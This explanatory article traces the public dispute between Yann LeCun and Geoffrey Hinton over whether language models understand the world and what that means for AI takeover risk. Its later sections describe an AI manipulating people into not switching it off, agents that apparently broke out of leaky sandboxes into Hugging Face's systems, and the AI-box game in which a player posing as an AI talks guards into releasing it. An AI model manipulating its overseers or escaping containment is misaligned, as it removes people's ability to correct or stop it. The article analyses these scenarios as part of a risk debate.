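# How the LeCun–Hinton dispute over language models shaped their views on AI risk

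## The two researchers and their public dispute in 2023 and 2024

Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind almost all current artificial intelligence. Since 2023 LeCun and Hinton have disagreed in public about whether AI could escape human control, and each has tied his answer to whether the language models that run chatbots such as ChatGPT understand the world. LeCun argues that fear of extinction is premature because they do not, while Hinton believes they do and that people may therefore soon face something smarter than themselves that can manipulate them.

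### Shared work and the 2022 alliance

Hinton earned a degree in experimental psychology from Cambridge in 1970 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh in 1978, according to his University of Toronto biography. He spent most of his later career at Toronto and also worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023. LeCun, who is French, joined Hinton's Toronto group as a postdoctoral researcher in 1987, straight after his doctorate in Paris. He later became a professor at New York University, and in December 2013 he helped launch the AI research laboratory at Facebook, now Meta. He was Meta's chief AI scientist throughout the events described here.

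Hinton and LeCun both committed early to neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A paper that Hinton co-wrote in 1986 popularized backpropagation, the standard way to train such a network. The procedure works backward from an error in the output, computes how much each connection contributed to it, and adjusts every connection slightly to make the same error less likely. In 1989 LeCun applied the method to convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same small detectors at every position. For years few colleagues took this work seriously. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within about a year most of computer vision had switched to neural networks.

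The 2018 Turing Award followed. Some accounts date it to 2019, when the winners received it. The three laureates had reportedly been friends for more than three decades (Pringle, 2023, *'You could say I feel lost'*). In 2025, all three were among the winners of the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

In 2022, Hinton and LeCun were still on the same side of the field's main public argument. That March, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in *Nautilus* magazine. VentureBeat asked both men about his claim that autumn. Hinton said that deep learning "hasn't hit a wall" and called recent progress amazing. LeCun saw "no walls being hit" and thought progress was, if anything, accelerating.

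LeCun and Hinton already differed, though the difference was easy to miss. In the same interview, LeCun said he disagreed with people who thought AI needed only bigger models, and he had just published a blueprint for a different kind of system. He and Hinton had defended deep learning as a whole together, but they had made no joint statement about language models.

### The two terms in dispute

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. During training, the network receives a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word. Backpropagation then adjusts the network's connections so that the word that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. This process repeats over more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. To produce an answer, the program chooses a likely next word, adds it to the text, and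 runs again on the longer text. LeCun usually writes "auto-regressive LLMs", the technical name for models that work in this loop.

LeCun and Hinton agree that language models work by predicting text, but they disagree about what a network must acquire to predict well and whether that should be called "understanding". The question predates their dispute. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveyed a "heated debate" on it among researchers in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

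Existential risk, or "x-risk", here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The definition includes loss of control because people could survive an AI takeover but never be able to reverse it. It excludes job losses, biased software and disinformation, however serious they are.

### What changed in 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023. On 3 May, he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video that he had retired to speak more freely, and that he had recently changed his views about how well AI systems reason. He said that humanity's survival was under threat when "smart things can outsmart us". O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, reported the talk and added that Bengio was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns.

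LeCun seems not to have expected this. That spring, in a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he wrote that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton saw a significant probability of AI killing everyone. Aaronson replied that Hinton had recently called it "not inconceivable".

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton's name is first on the list and Bengio's is second, but LeCun did not sign.

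Signing the sentence commits a person to little, because it gives no probability or date for extinction, does not explain how it would happen, and does not mention language models. A researcher could accept everything LeCun has said about the limits of LLMs and still sign, believing that some later kind of AI might be dangerous. LeCun's absence from the list therefore suggests that the disagreement is about more than language models.

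### Main statements to the end of 2024

- April 2023: LeCun opposed a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful models, in a conversation that survives as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.
- 3 May 2023: Hinton, newly out of Google, said that he had changed his mind about machine reasoning.
- 30 May 2023: Hinton signed the extinction statement and LeCun did not.
- June 2023: LeCun publicly rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity, as Fortune (2023) reported.
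- 10 July 2023: Hinton (2023), in *Two Paths to Intelligence*, a lecture to computational linguists, took up whether language models understand what they are saying.
- September 2023: LeCun said that there was "certainly no existential risk" with current AI systems, in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*.
- October 2023: Hinton told the television programme *60 Minutes* that humanity might be at a turning point.
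- October 2023: LeCun told the Financial Times that prophecies of doom were misguided and "highly premature".
- Late October 2023: the two men clashed on X, formerly Twitter, over motives and regulation.
- 13 November 2023: Hinton described control as a subgoal useful for almost any goal, in a profile by Rothman (2023), *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*.
- Late November 2023: they clashed on X again, over expert opinion and over whether LLMs understand.
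- 15 February 2024: the Observer reported LeCun's view that a house cat outdoes the best LLMs, in an article that the blog climateerinvest (2024) reposted.
- May 2024: LeCun told the Financial Times that LLMs would never reason and plan as people do, a report that Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* excerpts.
- 8 October 2024: Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics and held the press conference that the University of Toronto's *In his words* recounts; Fortune (2024) covered his concerns about AI two days later.
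- October 2024: LeCun dismissed the idea that AI would soon be powerful enough to be a hazard as "complete B.S.", in a newspaper interview that the philosophy blog Leiter Reports quoted in *AI is "dumber than a cat"* (2024).

### The October exchange: motives

The first direct clash on X was over the motives for warning about AI risk and had little to do with how language models work. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, had told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring on strict regulation and shut out competitors. Hinton answered at the end of October, offering himself as a counterexample because he had left a big technology company to talk about the danger. VentureBeat, which covered the quarrel as it happened, described it as very different from the united front of a year before.

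LeCun sided with Ng, but wrote that at least one big company, meaning his own, was releasing its models openly and "not lying about AI existential risk". He then qualified the word "lying", saying he thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried but wrong. He attributed their error to a superiority complex, which led them to believe that they could be trusted with the technology but the public could not, and that superhuman AI would arrive very soon and share "all the characteristics of current LLMs".

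The second belief is the only point in the October posts where LeCun's argument about risk depends on his view of language models. It combines two claims, that superhuman AI will arrive soon and that it will resemble an LLM. Either could be true without the other, and LeCun denied both.

LeCun was harsher with Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who shares their concern. He accused them of "fear-mongering" that gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists, and wrote that he had given many arguments why their doomsday scenarios were "preposterous", according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) identifies the lobbyists he meant as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He portrayed Hinton as sincere and useful to people with something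 to sell. Around the same time, LeCun shared another user's list of unkind portraits of "AI alarmists", which called Hinton an "ultra-leftist, world-class eccentric", and admitted that he had giggled. The post is in a collection of his tweets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

### The November exchanges: expert opinion and understanding

In late November Hinton made a different argument. He wrote that LeCun thinks the risk of AI taking over is "miniscule" [sic], and that this means LeCun puts "a miniscule weight on the opinions of many other equally qualified experts". LeCun immediately replied that he simply thought Hinton and those experts were making wrong assumptions. Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again* printed both posts.

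Hinton's charge rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that nine of ten equally qualified people put the chance of a takeover at 10 percent and the tenth puts it at 0.01 percent. If the dissenter weights all ten estimates equally, he arrives at about 9 percent. To stay near 0.01 percent, he has to give the other nine almost no weight. The argument assumes only that the others are as likely to be right as he is, so it doesn't depend on any theory of language models.

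LeCun disputed that premise in his reply. Nine estimates count as nine pieces of evidence only if people reached them more or less independently. If all nine rest on the same mistaken assumption, the number of people who share it adds very little. This objection is fair in principle, but LeCun needed to identify the mistaken assumption and show that it was wrong, and his one-line post did neither. In October he had also written that the "vast majority" of AI scientists and engineers, himself included, shared his opinion of the existential-risk debate. Neither man cited a survey in these posts, so the exchange could not even establish which of them was in the minority.

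The third exchange, which Marcus dates to 25 November, was the first about language models. Hinton asked LeCun whether he thought that LLMs "understand" what they say. LeCun later reposted his answer with a summary, which is included in another set of his tweets on Hugging Face. In the summary, he said he had pointed out what current designs lack and would need to reach the intelligence of a cat, "never mind human level". He listed world models, which are internal models that let a system predict the consequences of its actions, and the ability to plan and reason.

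A reader who posted the thread to a forum for AI developers, under the title *Disagreement on LLMs*, described the dispute as one over whether LLMs regurgitate or have a deeper understanding of the world. This slightly oversimplifies LeCun's position, since he had written in October that there is a continuum between reasoning and "approximate retrieval", with LLMs "largely on the retrieval side". He also shifted the question when he replied to Hinton, who had asked about understanding what one says, with a list of what an animal needs to act in the world. A system could conceivably understand what it says and still lack much of what is on that list, in which case both men would be right by their own definitions.

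In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus sided with LeCun on understanding, because Hinton had "just an intuition" and no real argument. On regulation and risk, he thought it was LeCun who lacked a plausible case. Marcus was hardly neutral, but his split verdict is useful because it separates the two questions. Two months later, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, he claimed that LeCun had come over to his own position. That was about half right. LeCun was now saying that enlarging LLMs brought diminishing returns, but he had already doubted in 2022 that size alone would be enough. In November 2023, in a post also kept on Hugging Face, he still insisted that there was "No wall" and that deep learning would be the foundation of whatever came next.

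Soon after the thread on understanding, LeCun posted a numbered list of his expectations, none of which depends on LLMs being stupid. He began by predicting that superhuman AI will exist, and wrote that it will be under human control and will not dominate or kill people.

The friendship seems to have survived the dispute. In October LeCun had posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption saying that people can disagree about important things "but still be good friends", and Ng had shared one from a party for Hinton's retirement from Google. VentureBeat attributed the same sentiment to the "godfathers" as a group. Those reports came before the November posts, but Marcus, who was annoyed with both men by then, still remarked on how politely Hinton had treated LeCun in the thread on understanding.

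## LeCun: language models are too limited for the fear to be timely

In October 2023, LeCun told the Financial Times that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could rival even a cat at learning. He said current models did not understand how the world works and could not plan or really reason. In his view, human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental abilities, still required several conceptual breakthroughs.

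LeCun called the fear "premature," which is a claim about timing. In the same interview, he predicted that AI will become superhuman but remain under human control, a forecast he repeated in his November list. He thinks the question of control can wait because language models are limited, and he has other reasons for thinking that humans will keep control.

### What LeCun says is missing

A year later, LeCun told The Wall Street Journal that language models lack the persistent memory, reasoning, planning and comprehension of the physical world that a cat has, according to dig.watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*.

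The gaps in memory and reasoning follow fairly directly from how a language model works. Its connections stop changing when training ends, so after that it keeps track only of the text in front of it. It also does roughly the same amount of computation for every word, so it can do more computation on a hard question only by writing more words. LeCun told TIME in an interview published in February 2024 that people and animals have a part of the brain that serves as working memory, and that they can reason about a problem for a long time.

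LeCun argues that planning and physical understanding both require a world model, which takes the present state of the world *s* and a possible action *a* and computes the state that would follow, *s′ = f(s, a)*. A system with such a model can simulate many sequences of actions, compare each predicted outcome with its goal, and carry out the sequence that comes closest. In a conversation with James Manyika for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun gave the example of chemistry, where a computer that can predict the properties of a compound can search for the interventions that would produce a desired property. He thinks robots and industrial processes could work the same way.

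LeCun does not expect more text and computing power to fill these gaps. He told TIME that language models are useful but "not a path towards human-level intelligence". He would start with machines that learn world models by watching the world, as babies do in their first months, then add planning and perhaps a short-term memory. Even this approach would first lead to something like a cat's intelligence, and he thought the field was still very far from that.

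The cat comparison is easy to misquote. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) reported LeCun as saying that current models are "less intelligent than a cat", but his words to the Financial Times were about "learning capabilities". A chatbot passing a law exam is a fair objection to the Business Insider version but not to the original, which is about how quickly an animal learns how its surroundings work without a large set of examples.

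### Fifty times more data than the internet

LeCun backed up his doubts about text with a calculation, which he went through in the TIME interview. A large model's training text came to about 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of about two bytes each:

10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

A person would need 170,000 years to read that much, he said, which is about right for someone reading eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours. But LeCun put the flow of data through the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second, which gives:

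2 × 10⁷ bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By this count the child has taken in over 50 times more data than the language model, through its eyes alone. (The printed interview says 60,000 hours at one point. This must be a slip, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours, and the ratio would then be over 200.)

TIME's interviewer objected that the text encodes the entire history of human knowledge, while a small child's vision conveys only basic information about things like three-dimensional space. LeCun told him he was wrong and said that most human knowledge never gets into text, because people acquire it before they can speak and hold it subconsciously as common sense. He blamed chatbots' confident false statements on their lack of common sense.

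LeCun may be right about common sense, but his arithmetic does little to support the claim. Bytes measure how much data a channel carries, not how much anyone can learn from it. By his count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 72 gigabytes, yet the child learns next to nothing. He gives the child about 58 times as much data as the language model, so that advantage disappears if a byte of vision is, on average, less than 1/58 as informative as a byte of text. Text is repetitive too, but much less so than successive glimpses of the same room. Children born blind also develop common sense, without any of the visual data he counts. They touch things, move about and find out what happens, which fits LeCun's theory of world models better than a count of visual data does.

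The calculation also conflicts with his claim in the interview that language models need enormous amounts of data to reach a level of intelligence "that is not that great", because measured in bytes, it is the child who needs enormous amounts of data. His better evidence on efficient learning is practice time. He told the Financial Times that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that no car can train itself that fast. LeCun would presumably agree that the teenager brings 17 years of seeing and moving to the first lesson, since on his theory a good world model makes later skills quick to learn.

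### Jets in 1925

LeCun concluded that governments should hold off on regulation because AI still had far to go. He told the Financial Times that regulating the most advanced models in 2023 would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. He objected most to rules on research and development, which he thought would stifle competition and entrench the biggest technology companies.

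The analogy supports the reasonable point that lawmakers who write safety rules for a machine nobody has designed will probably write the wrong ones. It is not an argument against rules for machines that already exist. The first US federal law on aviation safety, passed in 1926, dealt with the aircraft and pilots of the day. The analogy also depends on there being plenty of time. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939 and the first jet airliner entered service in 1952, so a regulator who ignored jets in 1925 lost nothing. Ignoring human-level AI now is equally safe only if it is also decades away, which Hinton doubts.

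### Open release and the RAND study

LeCun's low opinion of current models also supported his case for giving them away. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2, which are the numbers that set the strength of every connection in the network. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it privately and retrain it, and the company that released them cannot take them back.

In the TIME interview, LeCun defended this mainly on grounds of diversity. He expected AI assistants to supply most of what people read and learn, and did not want a few companies on the American West Coast to control them. On safety, he said that current models "can't invent new things" and more or less repeat their public training data, so an attacker could get nothing from them that Google would not provide. He also cited a new report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, which he said had found that current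 systems do not make it easier to come up with recipes for bioweapons.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an experiment in which 12 main teams of three people played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. After seven weeks, experts in biology and security scored every written plan on a nine-point scale. Plans made with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to carry out. An extra team of people skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards did best. The researchers attributed this to the team's diligent reading of published papers, which supports LeCun's point about public information.

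Still, "it doesn't" is a stronger claim than the result supports. With so few teams, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a real improvement of half a point would be consistent with them. The study covered planning but no laboratory work, and it tested two models from the summer of 2023. The study says it did not measure how far those models were from being useful, and it recommends monitoring later ones. One model also refused many detailed questions. LeCun credited the result to models being "not that smart", but refusals may explain part of it, and someone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. The other model answered more readily and the teams using it did no better, so refusals cannot be the whole explanation.

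LeCun conceded to TIME that future systems are "a different story". For those, he argued that open release speeds up progress for everyone and that the well-meaning majority will use it to stay ahead, so a bad AI will always meet smarter good ones. Hinton compared open release to open-sourcing nuclear weapons. Handing out warheads would be unsafe even if good people had more of them, because one user can do damage that the others cannot undo.

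Whether AI is like that depends on the kind of attack. In software, defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaws an attacker would look for. Biology looks worse for LeCun's position. Mouton and colleagues mention that a university laboratory might recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine can cost over $1 billion to develop. If a model ever gave real help to a biological attacker, giving defenders a better model would not obviously make up for it. The RAND result gives some reason to think that Hinton's comparison did not fit the models of 2023, but LeCun was also defending the open release of later, much more capable ones.

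### Reasoning and planning since 2024

LeCun's claims about reasoning and planning have held up poorly. From 2024 on, developers trained language models to write out their working at length before answering, which lets a model use more computation on harder questions. They did this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

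METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. This was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

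These numbers are less certain than they look. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time hardly changed, but that plausible errors in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, 27 hours could be anything from about 12 to about 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the early part of the trend overstates the models' progress. The recent part does not have this problem. Even 12 hours of skilled work is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement to TIME that language models "can't plan anything other than things they've been trained on".

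The claim that language models cannot invent anything new was disproved, at least for mathematics, on 20 November 2026, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that he found it with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, where he works. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. A day later, after several independent checkers had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

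No published proof existed for Claude to repeat. It is less clear how much the episode shows about planning, because Alpöge guided the work. By his account, as summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and then steered the work toward one in which he saw a chance to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

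Progress has been slower where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Everyday work may be harder for them than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projected task lengths were 33 and 41 times the lengths the two companies reported.

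### LeCun in Seoul, October 2026

By the autumn of 2026 LeCun had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. On 12 October, some weeks before the Riemann proof, he told a meeting on industrial AI in Seoul that today's AI only replays the knowledge humanity has built up, except in mathematics and software development. He had not made that exception in 2023. The Korean news site iNews24 reported in 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, that he still called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He had earlier used jets as an example of a machine too remote to regulate, but he now used them as an example of one that engineers had made safe, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

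Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LeCun explained the exception by saying that language models do well with predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, and that most real-world information is much less predictable. This explanation does not quite work, since a proof that eluded mathematicians for 167 years is hardly a predictable sequence. In both mathematics and software, a computer can check the result, which is what reinforcement learning needs. If LeCun's explanation is right, the exception should stay about as small as it is, but if checking is what counts, it should grow to include any field where people find a quick and reliable test of success.

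His claims about the physical world have held up much better. He said in Seoul that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does without any training, and that no car is fully autonomous at "level five", meaning able to drive anywhere a person can. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within set areas, which is level four. They also took years and vast amounts of driving data to develop, while a teenager needs only some hours of practice. His explanation has changed, however. According to the Chinese finance portal 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he now grants that language models learn effectively from images and video as well as text, but says they still have no reliable grasp of cause and effect. If so, the problem is how they learn, and the comparison between text and the optic nerve was irrelevant.

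The capability argument now rests on bodies and efficient learning, and it is not obvious that an AI would need either to be dangerous. Software is one of LeCun's two exceptions, and it runs banks, power grids and the AI companies themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them and that the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. That may well be true, but it is a point about containment, whereas in 2023 he could still say that the models were not capable of planning.

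## Hinton: systems that understand could surpass and manipulate people

Hinton thinks an AI that can talk doesn't need a body to be dangerous. In September 2026 he told the BBC that it could "cause complete chaos just by talking to people", according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026). His reasoning dates from 2023, when he argued that language models understand what they read and that digital networks can learn in a way brains cannot match. He concluded that machines may soon reason better than people and talk them out of using the off switch.

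### Predicting the next word

As the first step in his argument, Hinton conceded to *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that chatbots are just trying to predict the next word, but said that to do that "you have to understand the sentences". He added that predicting really accurately takes real intelligence (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023).

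An example shows why he thinks so. Anna absent-mindedly puts the milk in the cupboard and the bread in the fridge. In the morning she opens the fridge and takes out the... Stock phrases suggest "milk" as the next word, and only a reader who remembers Anna's mistake will expect "bread". Training penalizes a model by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that relies on stock phrases might give "bread" a probability of 0.1, for a penalty of 3.3 bits. One that keeps track of where Anna put things might give it 0.99, for a penalty of 0.014 bits. If one word in a hundred is like this, keeping track lowers the average penalty by about 0.03 bits a word. Training on trillions of words can pick up gains that small.

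The weak point in this argument is the word "accurately". Perfect prediction would require something that functions as understanding, but a model can predict most words in most texts from grammar, stock phrases and memory, so it can score well while remaining far from perfect. Experiments are needed to establish how far GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had progressed toward understanding.

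Hinton also has a theory of what goes on inside the models, which he explained in dig.watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). In 1985 he built a tiny language model, with a few thousand connections and sequences three words long, to study how people grasp meaning. It learned a set of features for each word and how the features of some words predict the next word. This combined two older theories, one that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and one that it is a bundle of features. Hinton believes today's models work the same way on a vast scale, and that people do too. Marcus was therefore unfair to say that Hinton had "just an intuition". But the argument now depends on a theory of the human mind, and Hinton's main support for it is that large language models are the best model anyone has of how people understand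 language, which may still be wrong.

### One riddle about paint

For *60 Minutes*, Hinton typed a riddle of his own into GPT-4 about how to make every room in his house white in two years' time. The rooms are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and let the yellow ones fade. The answer also included a warning that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources and that the colors might not match later. Hinton had not thought of the color mismatch, and he said he believed that GPT-4 "definitely understands".

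A single correct answer refutes the claim that a language model could never combine a fact about paint with a deadline, but it is little evidence of how often GPT-4 would do so. Hinton chose the riddle himself, viewers saw one run, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the training text contained similar puzzles. Changing the details would have made a better test. If yellow paint takes three years to fade, the yellow rooms need painting too, and a model that had merely matched the wording would probably still answer that they don't.

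Hinton later supplied a counterexample in a 2025 interview, when he asked GPT-4 how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. GPT-4 said two, but the answer is one, because Sally is one of the two sisters. Hinton also admitted that he tends to believe what the chatbot tells him, even though he should probably be suspicious. Business Today covered the interview in *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot* (2025).

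Neither one failure nor one success proves much about whether a model can reason, and Hinton has made a similar argument about failures. Researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models failed at logic puzzles once the puzzles became hard enough, and some readers concluded that the models do not really reason. In dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton compared the models to a young person who solves the easy puzzles, takes longer over harder ones and gives up on the hardest. He argued that most people would say this person reasons badly, not that the person doesn't reason at all.

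Marcus set a higher standard in his reply to the *60 Minutes* interview, where he wanted systems that could reason flexibly about unfamiliar things "in a reliable way". Downes objected in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that this changes the question, because a system can understand something without being more intelligent than people. Downes is right about the word "understand", but Marcus's standard is more useful for judging danger, since a machine that loses track of its task every few steps could not carry out a long plan against anyone's wishes. Models were weak by that standard in 2023 but are much stronger in 2026, when they can finish a day's skilled work.

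### What identical copies can share

The second step frightened Hinton. He was trying to work out how a computer built more like a brain could run a language model on 30 watts instead of megawatts. For 50 years he had assumed that making computers more brain-like would make them better. He told Thompson that he realized at the beginning of 2023 that digital computers have an advantage "the brain can never have", because they can run many exact copies of one network.

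Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies whose connections all have the same strengths, *w*. Each copy reads a different part of the training text. Backpropagation then gives each copy a gradient, *g*, which is a list showing how a small change in each connection would affect the error on the text that copy has read. The copies pool their lists and all make the same adjustment:

*w* ← *w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₁₀₀₀) / 1000

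Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Because the copies started identical and changed in the same way, they are still identical, and every copy has learned from text that only one of them processed.

People cannot do this. No two brains have the same wiring, so a list of changes to one person's connections would be useless to anyone else. A speaker can only produce sentences, and listeners have to work out what to change in their own heads. Hinton says that digital copies share "trillions of bits". That is about right for a network with a trillion connections, since at 16 bits per connection it would exchange 16 trillion bits in each round. A sentence of 100 letters carries roughly 100 bits, by Claude Shannon's estimate for English.

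Like LeCun's calculation about the optic nerve, this comparison measures how much data is transferred, not how much is learned. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2018) found that 99.9 percent of this traffic was redundant in the networks it tested. But a thousandth of 16 trillion is still 16 billion, so Hinton's conclusion easily holds.

A second, more important qualification is that copies of a model share what they learn only during training. In May 2023 Hinton said that whenever one copy learns anything, "all the others know it", as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. But after training, what one copy picks up in a conversation does not reach the others unless the company trains the model on it.

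Hinton also told *60 Minutes* that the biggest chatbots of 2023 had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet knew far more than a person. He inferred that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". But the brain also uses its connections to see, move and keep the body running, so counting the facts a person knows understates what the brain stores. LeCun would also point out that the chatbot was trained on text that would take a person 170,000 years to read.

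Both men can be right because they measure different things. A child learns a lot from little experience and has more than enough connections, while a language model stores what it learns from an enormous amount of experience in relatively few connections. Hinton's measure seems more relevant to the question of danger. Copies of a model working in parallel get through those 170,000 years of reading in months, so a machine that learns inefficiently from each page can still end up knowing more than any person.

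When Thompson suggested that Hinton was more worried than LeCun because he thought the systems were more powerful, Hinton agreed that this was "a main difference". He said that AI was already intelligent, whereas LeCun thought a cat was more intelligent.

### The off switch

In the third step, Hinton moves from how AI learns to why it could be dangerous. He told *60 Minutes* that within five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". Asked why people couldn't just turn off a malevolent system, he said it would manipulate them, having learned how from every novel ever written and all of Machiavelli. He had told his audience in May that machines unable to pull levers themselves could "get us to pull levers". He ended the interview by linking the warning to his first step, saying that "because they understand, we need to think hard about what's going to happen next".

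It is easier to test whether an AI can persuade people than whether it understands them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the United States take part in short online debates about a social or political question, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, its odds of increasing the participant's agreement with its side were 81 percent higher than a human opponent's (95 percent confidence interval: 26 to 161 percent). Without them, it was about as persuasive as a human opponent.

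Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments, published in Science as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points compared with a control group. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and telling it which strategy to use did so by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point, so the advantage that Salvi and colleagues found from using personal facts may not hold generally.

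These results only partly support Hinton's argument. Language models can clearly change minds, but his argument suggests that persuasiveness should rise steeply with general ability, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added only about 1.6 points. The most persuasive models succeeded by packing their replies with factual claims, not by Machiavellian cunning, and more of those claims were false.

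People may also give up an opinion on a policy easily because nothing happens to them if they are wrong. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid 1,242 people to answer quiz questions correctly while a chat partner, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them toward a right or a wrong answer. Participants followed the model 67.5 percent of the time and the human 59.9 percent. Still, people who are unsure of a quiz answer have good reason to take advice.

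A guard with orders to shut down an AI is in a different position, because the guard knows what the right action is, expects the machine to argue and can refuse to listen. In the closest thing to a test, an informal game in 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box. Using only text, he persuaded two people in a row to let him out, though both had been confident that they would refuse. He kept the conversations secret, and the players risked very little by letting him out.

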